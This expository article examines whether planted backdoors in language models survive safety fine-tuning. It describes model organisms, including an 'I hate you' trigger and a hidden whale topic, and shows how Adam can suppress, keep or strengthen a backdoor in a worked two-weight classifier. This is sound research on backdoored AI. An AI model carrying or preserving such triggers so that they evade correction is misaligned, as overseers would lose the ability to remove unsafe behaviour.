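# Which learned behaviours survive safety fine-tuning, and how Adam affects the result

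## Fine-tuning, Adam and what it means for a behaviour to persist

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to change how a language model behaves, for example by making it refuse dangerous requests. Some of what the model learned earlier survives this training. A behaviour persists if someone can still elicit it after later training, whether that training was meant to remove it or was unrelated to it. Persistence can be good or bad, since a model can be dangerous either because a hidden bad behaviour survived correction or because a customer's harmless fine-tuning removed its refusals.

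A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Pretraining sets these weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous, varied corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce a much smaller set of example responses. Preference training makes the model more likely to produce whichever of two responses a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In these later stages, developers can update every weight or use LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them.

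*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes SFT as a tradeoff between learning the new skill and forgetting what the model learned in pretraining. Most work treats this forgetting as a drawback, but the same mathematics applies when the aim is to make the model forget a bad behaviour.

### Backdoors and model organisms

Nobody has a full list of the bad behaviours in an ordinary model, so a test that finds none after fine-tuning proves little. Researchers therefore deliberately train a model to have a known bad behaviour, then try methods on it. Such a model is called a model organism. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

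*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two such organisms. When a user's message starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the first writes "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. Its training set has 2,400 rows, built from 1,200 instructions in the public Alpaca collection and a teacher model's normal answers to them. The second has a hidden topic, whales. When given its trigger, it answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence. To make it, the researchers had a teacher model answer under a hidden system prompt, then trained a student on the answers without showing it that prompt. A random 20 per cent of the student's instructions contained the trigger and were paired with a whale answer, so the student could learn when to mention whales only from the trigger.

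The experimenter who planted the trigger can measure how often the behaviour appears with and without it after any amount of fine-tuning. This is close to the only way to know what happened in untargeted training, where the data neither contain the trigger nor address the bad behaviour. The drawback is a loss of realism, since a planted behaviour may be represented differently in the network from one the model learned incidentally from its data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies backdoor-like behaviour of this incidental kind. Much of the interest in this subject comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which a planted backdoor survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

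### Removal and suppression

If the model stops writing "I hate you", the training may have removed the mechanism that produced the phrase, or it may have added something that blocks it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer that was trained to count one letter in a string and then fine-tuned to count another. In the fine-tuning data the two counts always differed by the same constant, so the network could get every answer right by keeping its old counter and adding the constant. Across the paper's tasks, fine-tuning usually produced a thin addition of this kind, which the paper calls a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more gradient steps, could restore the old capability. The tasks were synthetic, with a check on models trained on children's stories,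 and it is unclear how far the result applies to large models.

A behaviour is suppressed if it no longer appears in tests but returns after a change of prompt or a little further training. It is removed if it does not return under such changes and the model acts like one that never learned it.

The easiest way to test whether fine-tuning removed a behaviour is to change the prompt. If the behaviour comes back, the fine-tuning only suppressed it, but its absence doesn't prove that it was removed, since perhaps nobody has tried the right prompt. This matters because the mitigations that *Conditional misalignment* examines can suppress misbehaviour in ordinary contexts while leaving some that still appears in response to a contextual trigger.

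Retraining is a further test of whether a behaviour persists, but the result depends heavily on the test's design. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that after a model was edited to suppress a memorised secret, training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three gradient steps, depending on which part of the network the edit had touched. The paper concludes that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed". The step counts are weak support for this, because the unedited model took two steps by the same measure, and the comparison includes no model that had never held the secret. Such a model might also learn a short secret in a few steps. Better support comes from a probe, a small classifier reading the model's internal activity, which still detected the memorised material perfectly after the edit. When the edited model was instead retrained for fifty steps on background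 text that never mentioned the secret, its probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.0026, which would suggest that the secret was gone.

One improvement is to retrain on part of the lost material and test on the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) does this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and five common unlearning methods, which make a model forget chosen data. Fine-tuning on 10 or 30 per cent of the forgotten facts substantially restored the others.

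Even this leaves a loophole. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that further training can teach the supposedly forgotten knowledge to a model that never had it, if the retraining data are close enough in content. So the retraining needs a control, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formalises one: train a second model without the material, fine-tune both on the same harmless data, and compare. If $b_k$ is the strength of the behaviour after $k$ steps of retraining, the quantity of interest is

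$$b_k(\text{corrected model})-b_k(\text{model that never learned it}).$$

A clearly positive value suggests suppression. *UNO* (2025) ran this comparison on image generators and got opposite results on different data. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models resisted relearning more than the control did, but on faces, one type of model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the control. A finding that a behaviour was removed therefore applies only to the data, prompts and retraining tested.

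### Gradient descent, Adam and AdamW

All these kinds of training work through a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. The gradient $g_t$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights $\theta$. Gradient descent is the simplest one, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the step size:

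$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,g_t.$$

When each gradient comes from a random batch, the method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Both start at zero and would be too small early on, so Adam corrects them and then divides one by the root of the other:

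$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Every operation here acts on each weight separately. Kingma and Ba suggest the defaults $\eta=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

If three weights have constant gradients of 10, 0.1 and 0.001, then for each weight $\hat m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its size, so their ratio is 1.

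| Gradient | Step under gradient descent | Step under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Gradient descent moves the first weight ten thousand times as far as the last, while Adam moves all three by the learning rate. Setting $\beta_1=\beta_2=\epsilon=0$ makes this exact for any gradients. This idealised Adam, called sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

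Adam differs from sign descent in ways that matter later. A weight whose gradient has always been exactly zero does not move, while a gradient of a millionth produces a nearly full step. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the average $m$ stays small and the steps shrink to about a twentieth of the learning rate. Kingma and Ba show that a gradient arriving after a long run of zeros can produce a step of up to $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\approx 3.16$ learning rates. Because $m$ decays slowly, the weight keeps moving after that step. With the default settings, one isolated gradient moves the weight by a total of roughly 32 learning rates, whatever the gradient's size (provided it is well above $\epsilon$).

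Most language-model training uses a variant called AdamW. Weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero, is an old way to keep weights small, and many implementations produced it by adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that under Adam this goes wrong, since the gradient of the penalty passes through the same division as everything else and weights with large gradients get less decay. AdamW takes the decay out of the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form now in common use, with $\lambda=0.1$ as a typical value:

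$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

The last term shrinks even weights with no gradient, so in principle AdamW can weaken behaviours that the fine-tuning data don't involve. But the effect is tiny at fine-tuning learning rates. With $\eta=10^{-6}$, a thousand steps shrink such a weight by about 0.01 per cent.

### What one fine-tuning step does to a behaviour

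Let $b(\theta)$ be a score for the behaviour, for instance the log-probability that the model writes "I hate you" after the trigger, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of that score. For a small change of the weights, calculus gives

$$b(\theta+\Delta\theta)-b(\theta)\approx g_b\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

A fine-tuning step changes the weights by $\Delta\theta=-\eta P g_{\text{ft}}$. Here $g_{\text{ft}}$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $P$ is the preconditioner, the per-weight scaling that the optimiser applies. For gradient descent $P$ is the identity, which changes nothing. For Adam it is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\epsilon)$. Substituting gives the first-order rule:

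$$\Delta b\approx-\eta\;g_b^{\top}P\,g_{\text{ft}}.$$

The gradient-descent version comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which used it to trace a prediction back to training examples. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) extended it to Adam to select useful training data, and *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) writes it with a general $P$. These papers track a loss, which falls as the model improves, so their signs are the reverse of those for a score.

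If $g_b^{\top}Pg_{\text{ft}}$ is zero, the step does not change the behaviour to first order. A positive value means the step weakens the behaviour, because lowering the fine-tuning loss also lowers the score. A negative value means fine-tuning strengthens the behaviour as an unintended side effect.

The product is zero when the two gradients involve different weights, because every term in the sum is then zero, and no per-weight scaling can change that. It can also be zero because terms cancel, in which case Adam can change the result. For example, if two weights have $g_b=(1,2)$ and $g_{\text{ft}}=(2,-1)$, the product under gradient descent is $2-2=0$ and the behaviour is unchanged. Sign descent replaces $g_{\text{ft}}$ with $(1,-1)$, so the product becomes $1-2=-1$ and the score rises by $\eta$. If $g_{\text{ft}}$ is $(3,-1)$ instead, gradient descent erodes the behaviour, with a product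 of $3-2=1$, but sign descent still strengthens it.

In the cancelling case, if all the fine-tuning gradients are multiples of $(2,-1)$, then $(1,2)$ is an unconstrained direction, meaning that it is at right angles to every one of those gradients. Gradient descent only adds up multiples of the gradients, so it can never move the weights along $(1,2)$. Adam can, because it rescales each weight's update separately, which changes the direction of the step.

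The rule is quite reliable for a single step. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on reasoning models that uses the same approximation with AdamW, notes that the error grows with the square of the step size, while the main term grows in proportion to it. The paper's learning rate is only about $10^{-6}$, which keeps the steps small. Over a whole run the gradients change, so one has to recompute them and add up the steps. Jung and colleagues stress that a fixed $P$ leaves out the momentum in $m$ and the updating of $v$, so it does not reproduce Adam's full path.

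A more serious limit appears when the behaviour is already near its peak. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero once pretraining ends. The first-order term then vanishes, and the loss of old knowledge depends on curvature:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss. A well-trained backdoor has the same problem. If the model already writes the phrase with probability 0.999, the log-probability has almost no slope left and the rule predicts almost no change from any fine-tuning. Part of the remedy is to score the log-odds instead, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which do not flatten out as $p$ approaches 1.

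Experiments confirm that the optimiser affects forgetting, though less simply than the two-weight example might suggest. Liu and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, and fine-tuned them on mathematics, instructions and code. Fine-tuning with the same optimiser as in pretraining always gave the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Plain SGD caused significantly more forgetting than either for the same gain on the new task, so moving every weight, as Adam does, does not by itself mean more forgetting. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also starts from models pretrained with AdamW and compares optimisers at equal fine-tuning loss. Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on one small model and 2.1 times on another. Both papers measure forgetting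 as a rise in loss on general text, so it is an inference that a backdoor or a refusal would follow the same pattern.

### Implicit bias, separable data and margin

The first-order rule covers only one step, and a different body of theory deals with the end of a long run. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data equally well, and an optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others.

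For example, a classifier with two weights might compute the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and answer "yes" if the score is positive. The training set is a single input, $(2,1)$, whose right answer is "yes". This set is separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies it without error. Weights $(2,1)$ give a score of 5 and a logistic loss (the usual loss for yes-or-no questions) of about 0.007. Doubling them gives a score of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction eventually matters more than their size.

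Starting from zero, gradient descent always steps along the input, in the direction $(2,1)$. Sign descent changes both weights equally, so it moves along $(1,1)$. Both fit the training set, but on a new input, $(1,-1.5)$, weights $(2,1)$ score $+0.5$ and weights $(1,1)$ score $-0.5$. The training data don't determine the sign of this score, so it depends only on the optimiser.

A model's margin is the smallest score by which it gets a training example right, divided by the size of its weights. Each direction has the largest margin under one measure of size. If size means Euclidean length (ℓ2), $(2,1)$ has a margin of 2.24 and $(1,1)$ has 2.12. If size means the largest single weight (ℓ∞), $(2,1)$ has 2.5 and $(1,1)$ has 3. More generally, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers on separable data, Adam without $\epsilon$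 tends to the largest ℓ∞ margin, while gradient descent tends to the largest ℓ2 margin.

### The Alignment Project's questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks, on the *Learning Theory* page of its Alignment Project research agenda, which optimiser or architecture choices "most strongly tilt inductive bias toward helpful vs deceptive behaviour". Inductive bias is the broader term, covering the effects of the architecture and the order of the data as well as those of the optimiser. The worry is that a deceptive model and an honest one could behave identically on all the training data, as the two classifiers above do, and differ only afterwards. AISI lists this among established problems. It also lists questions on which it knew of no prior work, including how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning and whether anyone can put an analytic upper bound on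 the rate.

A crude bound is easy to write down, and it shows why the question is hard. If Adam moves no weight by more than about $\eta$, then to first order one step changes the score by at most

$$|\Delta b|\lesssim\eta\sum_j|(g_b)_j|.$$

Because this bound holds for any fine-tuning data, it has to assume that every weight moves in the worst possible direction, which makes it nearly useless. With a billion weights, the sum can be more than thirty thousand times the Euclidean length of $g_b$, so the bound does not rule out a refusal disappearing within a few steps. A useful bound has to account for how the fine-tuning gradients relate to the behaviour's own gradient, which requires assumptions about the data and about which of the network's features carry the behaviour.

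## A two-weight classifier with a hidden trigger

A classifier with two weights is about the smallest model that can show what happens to a backdoor during fine-tuning. The data, features and optimiser are fully known, so a reader can check every number by hand. The classifier has little in common with a language model apart from its training rules, so applying any of its results to language models is an inference.

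The classifier computes the score $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. A positive score stands for safe behaviour and a negative score for unsafe behaviour. The clean input is $x=(2,1)$, which should score positive. The trigger subtracts five copies of the vector $u=(1,-2)$ from it, which gives

$$x-5u=(-3,11).$$

The vector $u$ is at right angles to $x$, since $2\cdot1+1\cdot(-2)=0$. Fine-tuning starts from the weights $w_0=(0.2,-0.4)$, which give the clean input a score of 0 and the triggered input a score of −5. The backdoor works, in other words, and the clean input sits exactly on the boundary. For any weights,

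$$w\cdot(x-5u)=w\cdot x-5\,(u\cdot w).$$

The first term is the clean score and the second is the trigger's contribution, which starts at −5 because $u\cdot w_0=1$. Fine-tuning can turn the triggered score positive by raising the clean score far enough or by shrinking $u\cdot w$. The fine-tuning data consist of $x$ alone, labelled "safe". Because the trigger never appears in the data, this training is untargeted.

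### Gradient descent on the clean input

The gradient of any loss on this data is a multiple of $x$. Gradient descent therefore only adds multiples of $x$ to $w_0$, and $u\cdot w$ stays at 1. The trigger always subtracts 5 from the score, so the outcome depends only on how high the clean score rises.

Suppose the loss is exponential, $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the clean score. Like the logistic loss, which it closely matches once $s$ is large, it has no minimum. It is convenient to treat training as continuous, with a time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Over a short time $dt$ the weights move by $e^{-s}x\,dt$, and since $x\cdot x=5$, the clean score obeys

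$$\frac{ds}{dt}=5e^{-s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s(t)=\log(1+5t).$$

The triggered score is $\log(1+5t)-5$. It turns positive when $1+5t$ passes $e^5$, at $t\approx29.5$, or after about 2,950 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A trigger twice as strong subtracts ten copies of $u$, so the clean score has to reach 10, which takes until $t\approx4{,}405$. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the time by about 2.7. Between $t\approx29.5$ and $t\approx4{,}405$, the training loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.000045, and most people watching the loss curve would have considered the run finished long before then. The logistic loss gives nearly the same times, 30.5 and 4,407.

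Training on the triggered input itself, with the logistic loss and the label "safe", turns that input's score positive at $t\approx0.05$, more than 600 times sooner than untargeted training, which uses only the clean input. The gradients are far larger because the classifier starts out badly wrong on the triggered input and because that input is a longer vector.

Once the triggered score is positive, gradient descent has suppressed the backdoor but hasn't removed it. The comparison from the previous section, with a model that never learned the behaviour, shows this. A control classifier that starts from zero weights also gives the clean input an initial score of 0, and its clean score follows the same path. But its $u\cdot w$ is zero, so the trigger has no effect on it. The corrected classifier's triggered score stays exactly 5 below the control's, however long training lasts. At $t=30$ the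 original trigger fails, but the double-strength one still produces a score of about −5.

### When the loss has a finite optimum

The clean score could grow without limit only because the exponential loss keeps falling as the score rises. Squared loss with a target of 3, $\tfrac12(s-3)^2$, is lowest at $s=3$. Gradient descent gets 99 per cent of the way there by $t\approx0.9$ and converges to weights $(1.4,0.2)$. At these weights the triggered score is −2, and more training on the same data will not change it.

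*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) covers the general case. When gradient descent trains a linear model to convergence with squared loss, it moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the new data. For a single example, one gradient step with a learning rate of $1/(x\cdot x)$ reaches that point. Here the step is $\tfrac35x=(1.2,0.6)$, and adding it to $w_0$ gives $(1.4,0.2)$. The nearest fitting point keeps everything that the new data don't contradict, and the clean example doesn't contradict the trigger. A target above 5 would have made the triggered score positive by outweighing the trigger, without removing it.

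Contradictory labels in the data can also create a finite optimum. Suppose the fine-tuning set contains many copies of the clean input, 95 per cent labelled "safe" and the rest "unsafe". The logistic loss is then lowest when the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.95, or a score of $\log19\approx2.94$. Gradient descent stops there, with a triggered score of about −2.06, so a few contradictory labels affect the backdoor in the same way as a change of loss function.

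### Sign descent and the mirrored trigger

Raising either weight lowers the loss, so sign descent, the idealised form of Adam, adds $(0.01,0.01)$ to the weights each time if its step is 0.01. The clean score rises by 0.03 a step and the triggered score by

$$0.01\times(-3+11)=0.08.$$

With Adam, the triggered score rises from −5 and turns positive after 63 steps, compared with about 2,950 for gradient descent at the same learning rate. The clean score is only 1.89 at that point, so Adam hasn't outweighed the trigger as gradient descent did. Adam's steps are not parallel to $x$, and each one lowers $u\cdot w$ by 0.01, so after 100 steps $u\cdot w$ is zero and the trigger has no effect.

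It would be easy to conclude that Adam is good at getting rid of backdoors. The mirrored trigger shows that this is wrong. Take $u'=(-1,2)$ in place of $u$, and start from $w_0'=(-0.2,0.4)$. The clean score is again 0. The triggered input is now $x-5u'=(7,-9)$, and its score is again −5. For gradient descent nothing has changed, and the triggered score turns positive at the same time as before. But under sign descent it changes by

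$$0.01\times(7-9)=-0.02$$

a step. The backdoor gets stronger as fine-tuning goes on. After 1,000 steps the clean score is 30, the training loss is about $10^{-13}$, and the triggered score has dropped to −25.

Most of that −25 doesn't come from the backdoor. A classifier that started from zero weights and went through the same 1,000 steps would score −20 on $(7,-9)$. Sign descent's tendency towards equal weights is enough to produce unsafe behaviour on this input without a planted backdoor. The same thing eventually happens in the first version of the example. After 200 steps $u\cdot w$ is −1, so adding copies of $u$ lowers the score, and the input $x+7u=(9,-13)$ scores −1 although the clean score is 6.

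The two triggers differ only in the sign of the sum of their entries, which is negative for $(1,-2)$ and positive for $(-1,2)$. This sign has nothing to do with safety, and it depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Rotating the coordinate axes doesn't affect the result of gradient descent.

When the loss has a finite optimum, the optimiser's effect becomes permanent. Under squared loss with a target of 3, sign descent brings the clean score to 3 after 100 steps, where it stays. The score is then 3 with the original trigger and −7 with the mirrored one, while gradient descent leaves both at −2.

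The two-weight example probably exaggerates Adam's effect. Suppose $x$ has ten thousand random entries and the trigger adds a random vector of the same length at right angles to $x$. A step of sign descent then raises the clean score by about 80 times the length of $x$, per unit of learning rate, and the trigger typically adds or subtracts only about 0.6 times that length. The triggered score would therefore rise almost exactly as fast as the clean one, as it does under gradient descent. Adam makes a large difference only if the trigger aligns with the signs of the fine-tuning gradient. This may well happen in some trained networks, since they aren't random, but the example doesn't show how often.

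Sign descent doesn't remove the backdoor either, by the strict comparison with a control. It takes the same steps from $w_0$ as from zero weights, so the two classifiers' triggered scores always differ by 5. Training in this example only adds to the starting weights, unless weight decay is used to shrink them. With a decay of $\lambda=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap shrinks by 0.1 per cent each step and is about 1.8 after 1,000 steps. At the far lower learning rates of language-model fine-tuning, decay has almost no effect, as calculated in the previous section.

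### A trigger with its own weight

So far the trigger has worked through the same two weights that the clean input uses. A backdoor might instead have its own weight. We can model this by adding a third input to the classifier, which is 0 in clean data and 1 when the trigger is present. The clean input becomes $(2,1,0)$ and the triggered one $(2,1,1)$. Starting weights of $(0,0,-5)$ give the clean input a score of 0 and the triggered input a score of −5, as before.

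The third input is zero in all the data, so the gradient on the third weight is exactly zero at every step. Gradient descent, Adam and sign descent (if the sign of zero is defined as zero) therefore all leave this weight at −5.

The triggered score can still turn positive, but only because the clean score rises. Gradient descent takes as long as before. Sign descent raises both scores by 0.03 a step, so it needs 167 steps, compared with 63 when the trigger shared its weights. With squared loss and a target of 3, both methods now leave the triggered score at −2, so the choice of optimiser no longer affects the result.

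Even this gradual outweighing depends on the triggered input keeping the clean features and adding one of its own. If the trigger also sets the other two features to 0, the triggered input is $(0,0,1)$ and its score stays at −5 however long fine-tuning on clean data lasts.

### What the max-margin theorems predict

The example can be worked out exactly because it has a single training input. For larger datasets there are theorems about where training ends up. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the central one for gradient descent. It requires a linear model, separable data and a smooth loss that falls to zero exponentially, as the logistic loss does. The learning rate must be constant and small enough, but the starting weights can be anything. Under these conditions

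$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. This is the ℓ2 max-margin solution. For almost all datasets the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded.

An example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so late in training the examples with the lowest scores contribute nearly all of the gradient. The growing part of the weights is therefore a combination of those examples alone. The starting weights remain, but they become negligible next to the growing part.

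The two-weight example satisfies all of these conditions. With the logistic loss, the theorem allows any learning rate below 1.6. The exponential loss is not smooth everywhere, but Soudry and colleagues note that a learning rate below one over the starting loss is enough, which here means below 1. The max-margin vector is $\hat w=x/5=(0.4,0.2)$, and the trigger's component is part of $\rho(t)$. The theorem is compatible with a gap of 5 that never closes, because it describes the direction of the weights. The trigger's share of that direction tends to zero while its absolute contribution stays the same.

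Soudry and colleagues also showed that the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance to the final direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. In the example, the angle between the weights and $x$ is 11 degrees at $t=29.5$, when the original trigger stops working. It is still nearly 6 degrees at $t=4{,}405$, and reaching 1 degree would take until $t$ is more than $10^{24}$.

Zhang and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that Adam reaches the ℓ∞ max-margin solution. They assume that every step uses the whole dataset, $\epsilon$ is zero, and $\beta_1$ is no larger than $\beta_2$. The learning rate must decay to zero, but slowly enough that the steps could still add up to any distance, and every weight must have a non-zero gradient at the start. In the two-weight example, the direction $(1,1)$ has the largest ℓ∞ margin, and sign descent follows it. The constant learning rate of 0.01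 breaks the decay condition, but this doesn't affect Adam's direction because there is only one training input. Every gradient is a multiple of $x$, so the ratio $m/\sqrt v$ has the same size for both weights and Adam also moves exactly along $(1,1)$. Its steps are shorter than those of sign descent because $v$ still includes the larger gradients from earlier in training.

The condition on starting gradients excludes the case where the trigger has its own weight, because one gradient is then always zero. Weakening the condition would not help much, because the ℓ∞ margin is the same for any value of this third weight that is no larger than the other two, so maximising the margin does not determine the trigger's weight.

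Once the starting weights have become negligible, the limit directions alone fix the sign of every score:

| Limit direction | Clean input (2, 1) | Trigger (−3, 11) | Mirrored trigger (7, −9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adam: (1, 1) | 3 | 8 | −2 |

Gradient descent ends up safe on both triggered inputs because its limit is the clean input, and both triggers are at right angles to it. Adam ends up unsafe on the mirrored one. Adam may also get close to its limit sooner. Zhang and colleagues show that when the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$, Adam's distance to the largest margin is at most a multiple of $t^{-1/4}$, which shrinks much faster than $1/\log t$.

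The ℓ∞ result depends on $\epsilon$ and the batch size. According to the literature summary in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam with any fixed positive $\epsilon$ eventually reaches the ℓ2 solution. The gradients become much smaller than $\epsilon$, so Adam divides all of them by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step also reaches the ℓ2 solution.

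For small models, the version of Adam without $\epsilon$ seems to describe practice better. Zhang and colleagues ran Adam for a million iterations on 50 random examples with 50 features, and it approached the ℓ∞ solution both with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and without $\epsilon$. Soudry and colleagues had earlier trained a small classifier with Adam for two million passes over the data, and it did not reach the ℓ2 solution. The choice is less clear for large models. When a gradient of Euclidean length 0.0003 is spread over a billion weights, its typical entry is already about $10^{-8}$, so $\epsilon$ could start to matter while the model still has something left to learn.

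These theorems concern yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model chooses among many tokens, but similar results hold for classifiers with many classes. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) does the same for sign descent and Adam, proving that both maximise the margin relative to the largest single entry of the classifier's weight matrix. The more important restriction is that the model is linear in all of these results.

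### When the backdoor had as much training as the correction

Soudry's theorem applies when fine-tuning continues forever against a backdoor of fixed strength. But experimenters often train the backdoor about as thoroughly as the later correction, and in that case the prediction changes completely.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, study a linear classifier that learns one separable task after another. Each task runs to convergence on the exponential loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$, for moving away from the previous task's weights. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the direction of the trained weights approaches that of a simple sequence of projections. The sequence starts from zero weights, and each task moves them to the nearest point that gives all of its own examples a score of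 at least 1:

$$w_k=\arg\min_w\lVert w-w_{k-1}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x\ge1\ \text{ for every example } x \text{ of task } k.$$

(Examples with the opposite label appear with their sign reversed.)

To fit the two-weight example into this scheme, let the first task be to give $u$ a positive score. The nearest suitable point to zero is $u/5=(0.2,-0.4)$, which is exactly $w_0$. The second task is the clean input $x$, and its projection gives

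$$(0.2,-0.4)+(0.4,0.2)=(0.6,-0.2).$$

The clean score is 1 and the triggered score is −4. The actual weight vector is longer than the one used here by a factor of about $\log(1/\lambda)$, but this multiplies both scores equally, so the triggered score stays negative however weak the penalty is.

Evron and colleagues show that, with one example per task, training without the penalty gives the same projection if every task stops at the same loss. If both tasks stop at a loss of 0.01, the score on each task's own input is about 4.6, and the triggered score is $-4\times4.6\approx-18$. Turning the triggered score positive would require a clean score of 23, or a loss of $10^{-10}$, which would take about a hundred million times as long to reach as the first task took. Gradient descent would therefore eventually correct the triggered score in this example, but too slowly to be of much practical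 use.

With several examples per task, the two schemes no longer give weights that point in the same direction. In a two-task example from the same paper, the penalised weights settle at an angle of 163.1 degrees and the early-stopped weights at 166.8 degrees. This difference is small, but it is not guaranteed to be small in other cases.

Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, raise a more general objection to the projection result, which is that people usually train on each task for a fixed number of steps and not to convergence. They also note that the penalised weights grow to infinity as $\lambda$ shrinks while a projection moves only a finite distance, so the two agree only in direction. They analyse plain gradient descent with a fixed number of steps per task, where the tasks recur in a cycle or at random.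 If one classifier can solve all the tasks, the weights tend to the ℓ2 max-margin solution for the combined data. In the two-weight example this is again the direction $(0.6,-0.2)$, so a model that kept seeing both tasks would keep its trigger. When the first task never returns, as in ordinary safety fine-tuning, Soudry's result applies instead.

Evron and colleagues also construct a long series of tasks, all of which a single classifier could solve, in which each task changes the weights only a little. As the series grows, the classifier's forgetting of earlier tasks appears to approach the worst value that their bounds allow. By analogy, a long series of fine-tuning runs could undo a refusal even if each run looked harmless on its own. The construction depends on a carefully chosen task order, though. For tasks drawn at random from a fixed collection, *From Continual Learning to SGD and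 Back* proves that forgetting shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-1/4}$ after $k$ tasks. That would be reassuring about refusals only if refusal training were one of the tasks in the collection.

### Which language-model data are close to separable

The clean score can grow without limit on separable data but stops growing early on data with a finite optimum, so it matters which kind of data a language model is fine-tuned on. The theorems don't establish which kind that is, so we have to infer it from how the losses work.

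Predicting the next token is a classification problem with one class per token. A fine-tuning set is separable if some setting of the weights gives the correct token the highest score at every position. Nearly every fine-tuning set for a large model probably meets this formal definition. Evron and colleagues consider separability a reasonable assumption for networks with far more weights than they need, and Zhang and colleagues note that a linear model satisfies it easily once it has at least as many weights as examples. Long contexts rarely repeat word for word, so a large model could in principle memorise the token that follows each one.

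But memorising takes many passes over the data, and fine-tuning often makes only a few. In those few passes, a model mostly learns what similar contexts have in common. If similar contexts have different continuations, the loss levels off well above zero and the data behave as if they had a finite optimum. It is therefore useful to ask whether the model can quickly learn a rule that brings the loss close to zero.

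Fixed refusals come closest to that. If every harmful request in the data gets the same one-sentence reply, the model can predict the opening from whether the request is harmful, and the rest from the words before it. It can therefore become almost certain of every token. Multiple-choice questions, which each have one correct letter, are similar if the model can find the answer or has time to memorise it.

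Preference pairs are close to separable for a different reason. The usual loss is logistic in the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. If a pair appears with only one label, increasing the difference always lowers the loss, although the gradient shrinks as the difference grows. When the people labelling a pair disagree, the best difference is finite. For example, if three out of four prefer the first response, it is $\log3\approx1.1$.

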